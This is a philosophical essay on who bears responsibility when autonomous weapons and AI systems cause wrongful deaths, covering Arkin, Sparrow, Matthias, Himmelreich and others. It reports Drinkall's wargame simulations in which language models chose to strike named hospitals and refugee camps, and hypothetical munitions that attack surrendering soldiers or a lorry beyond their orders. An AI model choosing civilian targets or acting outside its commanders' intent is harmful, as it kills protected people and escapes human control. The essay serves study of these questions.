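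Armies sometimes turn part of a standard into a rule. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, reports that during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US forces had to refer a strike to the defence secretary or the president if they expected it to kill 30 civilians. Software can easily apply such a threshold. But the threshold determines only who must judge whether a strike is proportionate, and a strike that would kill 29 civilians could still be grossly disproportionate.

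The legal wording concerns what the attacker expected and anticipated, and the precautions must be taken "with a view to" avoiding harm. A commander who never thinks about the farmhouse has failed in her duty, even if the family happens to be away and nobody dies. Another commander may take every feasible precaution and still kill civilians without breaking the law. A machine might learn from thousands of past strikes to reach the same verdicts as experienced commanders, with results as good as theirs. That behaviour would be enough to meet a limit, but not to carry out a duty to judge. Chateigner (2026), in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in Military Operations*, similarly argues that international humanitarian law presupposes capacities for judgment that current AI systems lack.

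### Arkin's case for lawful robots

Ronald Arkin, an American roboticist, made the best-known argument for machine compliance in the late 2000s. He began by noting that frightened, exhausted or grieving soldiers sometimes shoot people they should spare. In a 2006 US Army survey, about one in ten soldiers and marines in Iraq admitted mistreating civilians or needlessly damaging their property. A robot has no life to protect, so it can wait until someone shoots at it before it fires. It does not want revenge, and it might also combine more sensor data than a person can and record what the soldiers around it do.

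Arkin proposed an "ethical governor", software that would check each planned use of lethal force against a coded version of the law of war and the rules of engagement, and block any that failed. This was an early design similar to runtime enforcement. It also had a component that made the human operator accept responsibility for a mission before it began. So Arkin was claiming only that the robot might kill fewer people unlawfully, not that it would be responsible.

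Hellström noted in *On the Moral Responsibility of Military Robots* (2012) that Arkin had deliberately set aside the technical problems, such as recognising who is a combatant. Software has since become much better at recognising objects, so this objection is now weaker for telling a launcher from a lorry, but it is still strong for telling a militiaman from a farmer who carries a rifle to protect his sheep.

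In *The Soldier's Share*, Schieman treats Arkin's claim as a serious empirical question but a separate one from who is responsible, which seems right. A fair test would give soldiers and machines the same missions and count all the wrongs on both sides, including crimes committed in anger and errors repeated by every copy of a program. Even if the machines committed fewer wrongs, the result would show only that they behaved better, and would not settle who is responsible.

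### How three language models chose targets

Drinkall tested which targets language models pick when they plan a campaign, a question closer to current military interest. In each simulation, the same model ran six unnamed nations that fought an air war over 14 turns. On each turn, a nation could take three actions from a list of 30. Half of the actions were strikes: five on military targets, five on "dual-use" sites that serve both soldiers and civilians, such as bridges and power plants, and five on civilian targets, including a hospital and a refugee camp.

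Drinkall ran each of three models 30 times, ten times in each of three regions. He measured the number of civilian strikes, the number of dual-use strikes, and the average and highest expected deaths from these strikes. To estimate deaths, he gave each kind of target the average toll of three real attacks. These averages ranged from 5 for a bridge to 221 for a residential area. The table shows the main results. The last two columns cover only dual-use and civilian strikes.

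| Model | Civilian strikes per simulation | Simulations with at least one civilian strike | Dual-use strikes per simulation | Expected deaths per strike, turns 1–4 | Expected deaths per strike, turns 10–14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1 | 3.47 | two-thirds | 17.43 | 24.9 | 37.4 |
| GPT-4o | 1.50 | about a third | 16.83 | 13.4 | 22.0 |
| Gemini-2.5 | 0.90 | one-sixth | 14.77 | 12.5 | 23.3 |

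If every nation used all its actions, each simulation had 252 actions, so even LLaMA-3.1 attacked civilian targets in only about 1.4% of them. That is still alarming because the list named the targets, so a model that chose to bomb the hospital had not mistaken it for a military target.

This is also the easiest failure to prevent. Deleting five options from the list would have eliminated civilian strikes without improving any model's judgment, but it would not have prevented the 15 to 17 dual-use strikes in each simulation. A strike on a power plant may be lawful or unlawful, depending on what the plant contributes to the enemy's war effort and who would lose electricity. A model could therefore follow the rule perfectly without being any better at applying the standard.

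Drinkall had no human players to compare the models with, and he acknowledges that giving them a list of actions, half of them strikes, may have encouraged aggression. All three models have also had several successors, so the percentages are a poor guide to how current models would behave. LLaMA-3.1 attacked civilian targets significantly more often than Gemini-2.5 in the same scenarios, so officials who choose between models are also choosing how much risk civilians will bear. They can still use Drinkall's method to test newer models before buying them.

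### Whom the law binds

Drinkall writes that language models can neither obey nor violate international humanitarian law, and he quotes the law professor Marco Sassòli's remark that "only human beings are addressees" of it. The law also binds states and organised armed groups, but not weapons. Drinkall is less careful in his abstract, where he writes that all the models "violated" the principle of distinction, the duty to direct attacks only at military targets.

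In 2019 the states that belong to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons considered a report which said that "accountability cannot be transferred to machines". Chris Jenks, an American law professor, thinks this is beyond reasonable debate. He explains in the Lieber Institute's *The AI Ethics Principle of Responsibility and LOAC* that machines lack agency and cannot take on legal obligations.

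Building codes limit how fast a lift may descend, and although a lift can meet the code, its owner is the one who obeys or breaks it. Similarly, a munition can meet a standard, and the commander and her state obey the law partly by using one that does. *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Blog of the APA, 2022) makes the same distinction, saying that autonomous weapons cannot commit war crimes and "can only malfunction or make mistakes".

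Jenks imagines a pilot and an AI system that each misidentify a school as an enemy command post, and asks whether the same mistake could be reasonable for the human and unreasonable for the machine. The pilot's mistake may be reasonable, given what she saw and how long she had. The machine's mistake is neither reasonable nor unreasonable in that sense. An investigator would instead have to ask whether the people who tested the system and sent it on the mission acted reasonably, and they may well have.

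None of this proves that a machine could not be *morally* responsible, because governments decided whom the law of war would bind and could decide differently.

### Understanding and control

Brey (2014) lists three features that most definitions of a moral agent share. Moral agents can reason and act with reference to right and wrong, others expect them to meet moral standards, and they are responsible for their actions and accountable for the consequences. According to Schieman, moral understanding would involve an ability to pick out what matters morally in a situation and give each consideration its proper weight.

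Language models have made it harder to say that machines plainly lack this ability. A current model can give many of the reasons a good military lawyer would give for and against striking the launcher beside the farmhouse. It is less clear that those reasons govern what the model does. Someone who has grasped why armies spare hospitals will spare them consistently. Gemini-2.5 spared every civilian site in five simulations out of six and attacked at least one in the sixth. The models that Jensen and colleagues tested also often changed their answers. People are inconsistent too, but an officer who bombed a refugee camp in one exercise out of six would soon lose her command.

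Some philosophers add that nobody can understand pain without having felt it, so a program without experiences can store a list of values but cannot value anything. If they are right, more consistent answers would not change that. But it is hard to think of a test that would settle the question.

Control over one's conduct takes more than operating without a pilot, which even a landmine does. Hellström therefore uses the term "autonomous power" for the amount and level of actions, interactions and decisions that an agent can manage on its own. A landmine has very little, and many of today's autonomous weapons do not have much more. In Jacobin's *The Killer AI Robots Are Already Here* (2026), Robert Sparrow made this point about a drone that killed three civilians in Ukraine in the summer of 2026: "There's not an enormous amount of choice going on there." People had chosen gas tanks as the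 type of target and pointed the drone towards a particular filling station, so it only had to recognise the tanks and crash into them.

Neither autonomous weapons nor soldiers would satisfy a stricter account of control that required agents to choose their own goals. Autonomous weapons "inherit their goals from us", according to the Blog of the APA. Schieman observes that if people acted autonomously only when they pursued their own ends, no soldier would ever have acted autonomously in war.

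A lieutenant can refuse to shoot prisoners, and his captain cannot remove that scruple overnight. A model may also refuse, but its owner can remove its refusals, as Nichols does, and someone else could restore them. If someone had drugged the lieutenant so that he could not refuse, we would blame that person for much of what the lieutenant did next. Training and propaganda also shape what soldiers will refuse to do, so the difference between soldiers and models is one of degree, but it is large. It suggests that whoever can rewrite a machine's refusals has the control that responsibility requires.

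### Punishing a machine

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer robots*, gives a different reason why a machine cannot be responsible, which is that we cannot punish it. This is part of a larger argument in which he also denies that programmers or commanders can fairly be blamed once a weapon really chooses its own targets.

Sparrow reasons that to hold someone responsible is to regard them as a proper target of praise or blame, and so of reward or punishment. If we cannot even imagine punishing something, we cannot hold it responsible. Sparrow thinks that punishment must make the offender suffer in a way that other people find morally compelling, so it is not enough that we can imagine docking a robot's wages, locking it up or destroying it. For this to count as punishment, we would have to feel, if we later discovered that the robot was innocent, that we had seriously wronged it and owed it something,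 and nobody feels this about a munition.

The argument depends on what punishment is for. Sparrow concedes in a note that offenders may not need to suffer if the aim is to reform them. Engineers can ground a faulty fleet to prevent further harm, then retrain the software. Hellström suggests that it might make sense to "punish" a robot that changed its behaviour in response to praise and blame. *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* (2023) goes further, arguing that engineers should aim to make military robots responsive to moral considerations and blame, that they will one day succeed, and that such robots will deserve blame for the wrongs they do.

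Engineers already retrain models after errors, but few people would call that punishment. A mechanic who recalibrates an altimeter corrects it without punishing it. A person who accepts a punishment connects it with what they did. Sparrow makes a similar point about child soldiers, who can make choices and kill but do not understand how a punishment relates to their crime.

If that connection is what matters, a machine that understood what it had done and why it was wrong would be a candidate for responsibility even if it felt no pain. Feeling pain without understanding why would not be enough.

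Copies also make punishment difficult. A loitering munition destroys itself when it strikes, so after a wrongful attack the only machines left to punish are others that run the same software but were not involved. Retraining them is sensible, but it does not give the milk lorry driver justice.

A responsible agent must also be able to explain itself. A language model can write a fluent explanation after a strike, but that explanation may not match the computation that led to the strike. Officers make up reasons afterwards too, but a court can compare an officer's story with what she knew and said at the time, and she has something to lose if it catches her lying.

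### Artificial agents and companies

Sparrow cites Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders, who argued in the early 2000s that a program can be a moral agent without free will, mental states or responsibility. They call an agent accountable for an act if it is the source of the act and the act can be morally assessed. People may then correct, isolate or delete the agent without first asking whether it meant harm.

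Saying that the targeting software was the source of a wrong and must come out of service is useful, but it does not make the program accountable in the military sense, because the program owes nobody an explanation. *Artificial Agency, Consciousness, and the Criteria for Moral Agency* defends the more common view that anything subject to moral standards is responsible for meeting them. It disagrees with Floridi and Sanders about what to call a moral agent, but their position does not undermine the claim that machines can behave well or badly without being responsible.

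Companies are a more serious challenge, because people already hold them responsible even though they cannot feel anything. In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, List (2021) argues that companies and advanced AI systems are both agents, since both have something like beliefs and goals and act on them. He describes an organisation as a kind of AI that runs on people instead of electronics.

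List discusses the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which sank in the English Channel in 1987, killing almost 200 people. An inquiry found sloppiness at every level of the company, but nobody bore legal responsibility that seemed to match the disaster. Treating the company itself as responsible, in addition to its staff, might have avoided this shortfall in responsibility. List had already defended this view of organised groups in *Group Responsibility* (2019).

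List tentatively extends this idea to machines. Parents help make their children who they are, but we do not normally blame them for what their adult children do. In the same way, he argues, a sufficiently autonomous machine is a new agent, distinct from its designers. Its designers, owners and operators may each deserve some blame for a disaster, but their shares may add up to less than we would assign to a person who did the same thing.

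The comparison with companies weakens Sparrow's claim that a responsible agent must be able to suffer, because courts fine companies and few people think this is a conceptual mistake. It gives much less reason to think that a machine understands what it does. A company understands through its people, which a munition doesn't have. After a sinking, for example, a company's directors can read the inquiry's findings, understand what went wrong and change the procedures.

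List would allow autonomous AI in high-stakes uses only if the system is a moral agent or someone has accepted liability for it in advance. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, a comment on his article, replies that requiring moral AI is too demanding, because it is technically difficult and there are other ways to check a system's quality. It adds that liability agreements can fill a gap in responsibility only if there is an independent reason to hold the group that accepts liability responsible. A contract can oblige a supplier to pay for a wrongful strike without making the supplier guilty.

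### Making a machine a legal person

Legislators can make almost anything a legal person, a bearer of legal rights and duties, without waiting for philosophers to agree. They have done so for companies and, in New Zealand, for a river. Bhargava and Velasquez (2019) quote the legal scholar Gabriel Hallevy, who argues that AI systems simulate human attributes much better than corporations do, so it would be unreasonable for criminal law to accept corporations but exclude AI systems.

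Resemblance to humans seems the wrong test of whether a machine can be responsible. Companies became legal persons because it was useful to trade with them and sue them, not because they looked human. In 2017 the European Parliament suggested considering a status of "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated robots, so that they could be responsible for making good any damage they caused, but the European Union has not created one.

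It is hard to see what legal personhood would achieve for a weapon. A munition owns nothing, so if a court ordered it to compensate the lorry driver's family, the state would have to provide the money, and it could pay them anyway.

A more common objection is that holding a machine responsible would shield people from blame. Drinkall uses the term "agency laundering" for when people distance themselves from a suspect act by blaming the algorithm. Some evidence suggests that the public would accept this. Hellström describes a 1995 study in which 21% of participants held a computer morally responsible for errors such as giving patients too much radiation. In a later experiment, people blamed a delivery robot more when it acted without asking for confirmation. Hellström adds that being inclined to blame a robot does not mean we are justified in doing so.

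Defenders of machine personhood can reply that blaming a machine need not reduce the blame on people. As Hellström points out, a superior who gives responsibility to a subordinate does not necessarily lose any, and a court that convicts a company can still convict its managers. Legislators could therefore make machines liable and state that this never reduces any person's liability. But convicting a machine would then achieve very little, and if a conviction did reduce someone's liability, it would shield that person from blame, as critics fear.

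*Institutionalizing proxy responsibility* proposes that a human oversight body take responsibility for decisions about going to war that AI systems help shape, because the systems are not moral agents. The members would need enough power over the systems for this to be fair, but people with complaints would have someone who could understand them.

### Present machines and possible ones

The argument concerns only present machines, and later ones may be different. Sparrow believes no machine will ever meet his conditions, but he does not try to prove it.

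Better performance alone should not persuade anyone that a machine is responsible, because even a munition that never made a mistake might not be responsible for what it did. Stronger evidence would be moral judgments that stayed the same when testers reworded a question, asked it again or rewarded a different answer. Researchers would also want to find that the reasons the machine gave matched its internal processes. After doing something wrong, it would have to recognise the act as its own, explain what was wrong with it and apply the lesson to cases that looked quite different. Its refusals would have to persist even if its owner wanted to remove them.

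An army might not want to buy such a machine. Bellaby (2021) argues that an AI capable of that much critical reflection would be unpredictable and dangerous as a weapon. Sparrow argues that a machine that could be fully responsible would also be a moral person, so we would have to mourn its destruction as we mourn a soldier's death. Armies want robots largely to avoid such deaths. The argument may therefore apply to nearly every machine that armed forces would choose to use, even if not to every machine that could be built.

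### Is compliance the wrong thing to study?

Elke Schwarz of Queen Mary University of London thinks debates about military AI give far too much attention to compliance. In *The Ethics of Responsibility in a World of Military AI* (Ethics & International Affairs, September 2026), she complains that work on "responsible AI" concentrates on what a system must do to satisfy the law. Lawful acts are not always ethical, so she thinks this focus risks leaving ethics with little substance. She traces the word "responsibility" to the Latin for pledging something in return, and takes it to describe a relation between people in which those who use force see the people it affects as human beings and not as data points.

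Schwarz (2025) argues in *On the new demise of ethics* that the law of war was never meant to be a checklist. On this view, people who decide to kill must grapple with the moral gravity of the decision, and fast systems leave them no time to do so. Even perfect compliance by a machine would therefore not fulfil the law's purpose, and a staff satisfied with such compliance would have misunderstood that purpose.

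Schwarz is right that a staff which has completed every required check may stop asking whether a strike is worth carrying out. But a no-strike list protects hospital patients whether or not anyone has reflected on their humanity, and the patients might well prefer a reliable list to a gunner who feels remorse afterwards. Schwarz could accept this and reply that the list deals only with the easy cases. She is less convincing when she treats it as obvious that machines cannot comprehend human life. She grants that AI may change our idea of agency but insists that moral agency is different, and she proposes no way to find out whether a machine has it.

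Filler, in *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026), argues that it hardly matters that AI cannot be responsible, because nobody has ever required a rifle or a cruise missile to intend anything. In his view, the ethical problem is that commanders may be unable to predict what an AI system will do. The law requires them to foresee the effects of their weapons reasonably well. A commander who cannot do that with a particular system should not use it, however sophisticated it is, and a simpler weapon that she understands may be the better choice.

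Filler agrees with Schwarz that reliability is not the same as ethics. He imagines software that learned in cities to flag certain behaviour as hostile and then flags the same behaviour in the countryside, where it is normal. The software has worked as designed, and the person who relied on its certification without considering where they were using it is at fault. Filler thinks arguments like Arkin's confuse consistency with morality, because a machine that never seeks revenge cannot recognise mercy either. But he does not want armies to give up AI, because a commander who rejects a tool that would have spared civilians, only to avoid guilt herself, has accepted harm she could have avoided.

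This is a sensible way to think about most present weapons, but a machine's unpredictability and its lack of responsibility are more closely connected than Filler suggests. Captains often send out lieutenants without knowing exactly what they will do, and mission command depends on this. We accept it partly because lieutenants are responsible for their own choices. A munition is not responsible for what it does, so its commander needs to be able to predict its behaviour much better than a captain can predict a lieutenant's.

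How well a commander must predict her weapon's behavior is a further question. Jenks points out that forces may want some unpredictability because it makes them harder to counter. A commander may also know how often her munitions mistake an ordinary vehicle for a launcher without knowing which vehicles, much as gunners know how widely their shells scatter without knowing where each will land. She can decide whether that error rate is acceptable. But if the enemy has since disguised its launchers, or the maker has updated the software, she no longer knows the rate, and by Filler's standard she should not launch.

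## Whether machines leave wrongful deaths with no one to blame

Suppose the commander knows how often her munitions misidentify an ordinary vehicle as a launcher. She keeps the mission short and picks an hour when the road is nearly empty. One munition still hits a milk lorry and kills the driver. The engineers did not intend this, the commander did not choose the lorry, and a munition cannot deserve blame, so the driver's death may seem to be nobody's fault.

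Philosophers use the term "responsibility gap" for cases in which a machine causes a wrong and no person can fairly be held responsible for it. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, described the problem mainly for civilian machines such as lifts and robot pets. Sparrow (2007) applied it to war. He argues that the programmer of an autonomous weapon could not foresee what it would do, its commander did not control what it did, and nobody can blame the weapon. He also holds that a war can be just only if someone is responsible for the deaths in it, and concludes that armies should not use such weapons. Matthias instead thought that society could not do without learning machines and would have to change how it assigns responsibility.

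Nobody can punish a present-day machine in a way that matters, so the argument depends on its claims about the programmer, the commander and the need for someone to be responsible.

### What the programmer could foresee

Matthias starts from the usual division of responsibility between a machine's maker and its user. The maker specifies how the machine will behave, which gives the user control over it. If a candle burns down a house, the person who lit it is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the maker is. Machines that keep learning after they are sold do not fit this division, because nobody can specify in advance everything they will do. Matthias imagines a robot dog that learns that galloping saves battery power, then gallops into a small child. No engineer programmed the gallop, and the parents may have had no reason to expect it. He adds that a machine that learns by trial and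 error has to make some errors, which better engineering could not remove.

Sparrow gives two reasons not to blame the programmer. First, the maker may have warned the buyer that the weapon sometimes attacks the wrong targets, in which case whoever sends it into battle accepts that risk. Second, a weapon that learns from experience may make choices its programmers neither predicted nor encouraged. Like List, Sparrow compares the programmers to the parents of grown-up children.

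The warning doesn't create a gap, because it passes responsibility to the buyer. The defence from learning depends on how precisely someone must foresee a harm to be responsible for it. The robot dog's engineers could not have predicted the gallop, but they could have predicted that a machine free to change its gait might knock a child over, and they could have limited its speed. The munition's engineers likewise knew that its software would sometimes pick the wrong vehicle, even if they had never thought of milk lorries. Matthias partly accepts this, allowing in a note that the maker of a lift that learns might be responsible for selling it without proper warnings.

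His argument is also weaker for a weapon whose software stops learning before launch, because testers can examine the same program that will be used in flight. They still cannot read a neural network's reasoning directly from the numbers inside it, so they have to infer from trials how it will behave. If a munition retrains itself between missions, someone decided to allow that and has to justify it.

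### What the commander controls

In Sparrow's main example, an autonomous aircraft bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The attack is not a mistake. The aircraft has correctly detected that they want to surrender but calculates, perhaps, that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden. Its commander never ordered the attack, and a human pilot who did the same would face trial for a war crime.

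Sparrow accepts that an officer who fires artillery is responsible when a shell lands off target, and that the autonomous weapons of 2007 were still similar enough to artillery for the same rule to apply. But if a weapon really chooses its own targets, the officer's orders influence its actions without determining them, so blaming the officer becomes less fair as the weapon decides more.

Several philosophers think military organisation already deals with this problem. Schulzke (2013), in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, points out that a chain of command distributes responsibility among people at different levels and limits how freely each can act. If an autonomous weapon operates within that chain, its creators and its military and civilian superiors can share responsibility for what it does. In the valley, those superiors would include the general above the commander.

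Schieman supports a similar view with the case of Steven Green, an American soldier in Iraq. The army had enlisted Green despite his criminal record. He told a psychiatrist, a chaplain and his battalion commander that he wanted to kill Iraqis, but his superiors left him on armed duty. He and other soldiers then raped a 14-year-old girl, and Green murdered her, her parents and her six-year-old sister. Green's guilt did not reduce the blame his superiors deserved for ignoring the warnings. Schieman thinks commanders have the same duty to judge whether a machine is fit to kill, even if this burden is unfair to them.

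Green's superiors, however, had plenty of warning. Their case shows that a commander is to blame if she arms a subordinate she should know is dangerous, but not that she is to blame if careful checks gave her no reason for concern. Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, answer Sparrow's comparison with child soldiers by arguing that Joseph Kony, whose Lord's Resistance Army abducted and armed children, is plainly responsible for the killings those children carried out. This example has the same limit, because Kony knew what the children were likely to do.

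Himmelreich (2019), in *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, argues that the commander has enough control even without a warning. By his definition, she controls an outcome if it follows in all relevantly similar situations when she gives a certain order, and does not follow when she doesn't give it. She does not control whether a munition hits this milk lorry, because on a similar mission it might hit something else or nothing. But she does control whether there are munitions in the valley that might hit something, so she controls the risk. Himmelreich thinks she can be responsible for taking it.

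Himmelreich compares this to the case of a killer who has two captives and a machine that kills one at random. The killer does not control which captive dies, but nobody would excuse him for that reason. Most commanders have better motives, so Himmelreich also imagines the head of a mountain rescue service who sends a team to save an injured climber. The climber and one of the rescuers die. The head has to answer for the decision and perhaps apologise, but may deserve no blame.

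This is a good reply to the claim that the commander controls nothing relevant, but it makes her responsible for the risk she took rather than for the death. Suppose two commanders launch identical missions at identical risk, and only one mission kills a driver. Both controlled the same thing, so on Himmelreich's account neither is more to blame than the other. That seems correct, since only luck separates them. The driver's family, whom only one of the commanders has to face, may still object that she is answering for a risk when they asked about a death. She can at least tell them why she thought the risk was worth taking.

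### Whether someone must always be responsible

Sparrow gives several reasons why someone must be responsible for deaths in war. An army that kills people without anyone taking responsibility treats them "like vermin". Grieving relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and what reasons that person had. If investigators cannot identify those responsible for war crimes, courts cannot prosecute anyone, and armies will have less reason to restrain themselves.

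One reply is that wars already contain accidents for which nobody is to blame. Matthias describes a peaceful example: a technician on Earth is steering a vehicle on Mars through a sandstorm, with radio signals taking 20 minutes to arrive, when the vehicle falls into a hole. Nobody is responsible, so society bears the loss, as it does for many accidents through taxes and insurance.

Sparrow concedes that accidents happen. He objects to weapons whose nature makes it *typically* impossible to hold anyone responsible for the casualties, so a few blameless deaths do not refute him. Devitt (2022), in *Bad, Mad, and Cooked*, draws on the political scientist Neta Crawford, who separates genuine accidents from deaths that result systematically from an army's rules, procedures and training, and argues that armies often call the second kind accidents too. A munition that hits a milk lorry once may have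 done so by accident, but if munitions with the same settings hit one every month, someone has accepted that rate or failed to look at it.

Simpson and Müller use the example of a fatal bridge collapse to explain when nobody is to blame for a death. If someone drove a seven-ton lorry over a bridge marked for five tons, the driver is to blame. If the builder put too much sand in the concrete, the builder is to blame, and probably the inspector too. But nobody is to blame if the cause was a flood expected once in 300 years and building the bridge to survive it would have wasted money needed elsewhere.

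They divide blame for autonomous weapons in a similar way. Governments must set the required reliability and test for it, engineers must achieve it, and commanders must use the weapon only in the conditions for which it was approved. Anyone who fails in their duty is to blame for the unjust deaths that result. Some deaths may remain even if everyone does their duty, because no weapon is perfect. Nobody is to blame for those, although someone may still owe compensation, as a drug company might for a rare side effect of a useful drug.

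The required reliability must therefore be high. Simpson and Müller say the weapon must expose enemy civilians to less risk than an all-human force would, and that the risk must be as low as technology allows. Reducing total deaths would not be enough. They explain why with an example from the philosopher James Lenman, in which 20 million people each face a 1 in 500,000 chance of dying, so about 40 are expected to die. One policy halves everyone's risk, which cuts the expected deaths to 20. Another cuts them to 11, but only by raising the risk for one million people to 1 in 100,000, five times what it was. The second policy saves more lives by sacrificing some people's safety to protect others. An army would do the same if it used machines to spare its own soldiers and killed more foreign civilians as a result.

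This is a better test than asking whether someone is to blame for every death, but armies could easily apply it too narrowly. If new munitions halve the civilian deaths per strike but make strikes so cheap that the army carries out three times as many, the overall risk to civilians rises by half. Simpson and Müller acknowledge a related worry, that such weapons may make governments too willing to go to war.

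They are less convincing on respect. They expect people to get used to autonomous weapons, as they got used to artillery, and to stop seeing them as disrespectful. But people can get used to being treated badly. Sparrow's point about the relatives still stands, although it supports less than he thinks, because it is a demand for accountability rather than blame. Someone must be able to tell the driver's family who sent the munition, why, and what that person knew about the danger.

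### Accepting responsibility in advance

People could also close the gap by accepting responsibility before anything goes wrong. The philosophers Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard call this a "moral gambit". People who design or use an autonomous weapon hope it will work as intended, but they accept moral responsibility for what it does even if they could not have predicted it. Taddeo and Blanchard think the gambit is permissible for non-lethal weapons but not for lethal ones.

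The gambit has practical advantages. A commander who knows she will have to answer for every surprise has a strong reason to ask for more tests and tighter limits, and nobody can later claim that the job was someone else's. It may also be fair to ask this of people in high office. A defence secretary who enjoys the power and prestige of the post could be expected to accept the risk of having to answer for failures he didn't cause.

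But accepting blame does not make it deserved. A mother who confesses to a burglary her son committed may go to prison, but she still did not commit it. Suppose two commanders send out the same munitions with the same knowledge of the risks, and only one has signed a statement accepting responsibility. If a driver dies, it would be odd to call the commander who signed guiltier than the one who refused, because whatever blame they deserve comes from the risk they took.

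The signature can still create obligations. Someone who has promised to answer for a weapon owes a victim's family an explanation, and perhaps a resignation, that she might not have owed otherwise. General Votel accepted responsibility in this limited sense after the raid in Yemen. But even this limited responsibility must be accepted freely. A captain who would lose her command if she refused to sign has not really accepted anything, and her superiors may have found an easy way to protect themselves.

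### Four different gaps

The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci distinguish four responsibility gaps, one of which is having no one to blame for a wrongful death. The table applies all four to the milk lorry.

| Gap | What is missing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone who deserves blame | Everyone took reasonable care, and the driver died anyway |
| Moral accountability | Someone who understands the act well enough to explain it | The commander cannot say why the munition chose the lorry |
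| Public accountability | An explanation that citizens can obtain from public bodies | The army knows what happened but keeps the findings secret |
| Active responsibility | People who know their duties beforehand and are able and willing to carry them out | Nobody thought it was their job to test the software on milk lorries |

Matthias and Sparrow wrote mostly about culpability, and solving that problem can leave the others unsolved. If a court convicts the sergeant at the console, the army may still not know why the software failed. If engineers work out why, their explanation may remain secret. A public inquiry might publish everything and find that nobody was at fault. Moral gambits guarantee that someone can be held responsible, but they don't help that person understand the machine.

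Armies can leave such gaps even when no AI is involved. In 2015 an American gunship attacked a hospital run by Médecins Sans Frontières in Kunduz, Afghanistan, killing 42 people. The US military punished 12 of the 16 personnel involved, including a general, with measures such as reprimands and removal from command. But the charity also asked who in the chain of command was ultimately responsible, and it never got an answer, according to an account by the journalist Jessica Donati that Devitt quotes.

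Of the four, only active responsibility might have saved the lorry driver. The other three concern what people can say or do about his death afterwards.

### Many hands

Blame can also seem to disappear because too many people were involved. In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum listed this "problem of many hands" as one of four barriers to accountability for computers. The others were that people tend to treat bugs as inevitable, that they tend to blame the computer, and that companies own software without accepting liability for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* notes that the more complex a system is, the harder it is to work out afterwards who was responsible.

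Suppose six people had a chance to prevent the strike on the lorry. A contractor labelled some blurred training pictures too quickly. An engineer chose the confidence threshold, a tester left rural vehicles until last and ran out of time, and an official approved the weapon from a summary. An analyst knew there was a dairy nearby but did not mention it, and the commander did not ask. Had they been more careful, each would have had a one in four chance of noticing the problem. Each can therefore truthfully say, "I would probably have missed it anyway." But if all six had been more careful and their chances were independent, the probability that at least one of them would have noticed was about 82%.

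Each person's excuse is true, but their combined carelessness probably caused the driver's death. All six people deserve some blame, so there is no real culpability gap. It is still hard to feel that six small faults add up to something as grave as a death. An investigator who looks at the faults one at a time may conclude that none is serious enough to pursue.

The case is different if all six did everything we could reasonably ask of them. Perhaps the analyst could not have known that the software confused tankers with launchers, and the tester could not have known about the dairy. The fault then lies in how the army arranged their work, since nobody had the job of putting the two facts together. Whoever designed that arrangement or left it in place may well be to blame. If even that person acted sensibly, no individual is to blame. Crawford would then hold the military organisation responsible,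 much as List would hold the ferry company responsible for the *Herald of Free Enterprise*.

### Good people who cannot act well

The six people around the milk lorry could all have done better, but others work in conditions that make it very hard to do their jobs properly. Crawford observes that armies tend to blame civilian deaths on a few "bad apples", who kill deliberately, or "mad apples", whose judgment has broken down. Devitt adds "cooked apples", decent people whose superiors put them in an untenable position. She worries that AI will produce more of them, because operators will have to accept outputs they lack the time and information to question.

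Her main example is a civilian case from 2018, when an experimental Uber car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Arizona. The software kept changing its classification of Herzberg, and the car sounded an alert only 0.2 seconds before it hit her. Uber had made the safety settings less sensitive because test drivers found them distracting, and the year before the crash it had cut the crew of each car from two people to one. The operator, who had been looking at her phone, was the only one held criminally liable.

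Devitt does not claim that the operator was blameless, since she could have prevented the death by watching the road. But people cannot monitor a reliable machine for hours without losing attention, as researchers have known since the Second World War, when British radar operators began to miss signals late in their watches. The managers who left one person alone with that task could have predicted what would happen, so they are still at fault, even if blame tends to fall on whoever is nearest to the accident.

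Being cooked can also do lasting harm to the operator. Some operators stop feeling responsible for anything, while others feel far more guilt than they deserve. Devitt proposes that researchers interview operators about particular decisions, asking when they felt free to use their own judgment, when they felt capable of deciding and when they felt responsible. These feelings are unreliable evidence of who is responsible, but they are more useful as a warning. If ten sergeants in an exercise report that they lost track of the munitions after the fourth launch, the army cannot later claim that an accident on the fifth was unforeseeable.

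### Three strikes on a milk lorry

In the first version of the strike, the commander reads in the test report that the munition's software often mistakes milk tankers for launchers at dusk. She launches at dusk, beside a dairy, although she could have waited until midnight. She is to blame even though she did not know which lorry the munition would hit, so there is no responsibility gap. If someone kept the report from her, most of the blame moves to that person. An army that still insists that "the system" failed is only reluctant to blame an officer. Filler thinks this reluctance is the most pressing danger, because commanders may use AI systems as a pretext for giving up their responsibility for judgment.

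In the second version, testers have shown the software 3,000 ordinary vehicles in every season, and it has mistaken none for a launcher. This is good evidence of safety but not proof. Software with a true error rate of 1 in 1,000 would still have about a 5% chance of a perfect result, and the trials are weak evidence about vehicles unlike those tested. A dairy then covers its tankers in a new reflective film, and in low sun the software mistakes one for a launcher. Nobody is to blame if the testers, officials and commander all took proper care.

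The glare might have fooled a careful pilot too, though, and we would not blame her either, so the machine has not created a special problem. Himmelreich counts a case as a responsibility gap only if a person who had done the same thing would have been responsible. The driver's family should get a full explanation and compensation, even though no one is to blame.

A small change to the example produces a real gap in responsibility. Suppose the munition correctly identifies the milk lorry but destroys it anyway because it is blocking the line of attack on a launcher, and nothing in the trials suggested that the munition would do this. A pilot who did the same would be guilty of a war crime. The people who sent the munition took a risk, perhaps a reasonable one, so any blame they deserve is far less than the pilot would deserve. Sparrow's case of the surrendering soldiers raises the same problem.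 Neither a chain of command nor a signed acceptance of responsibility makes anyone as guilty as the pilot would be.

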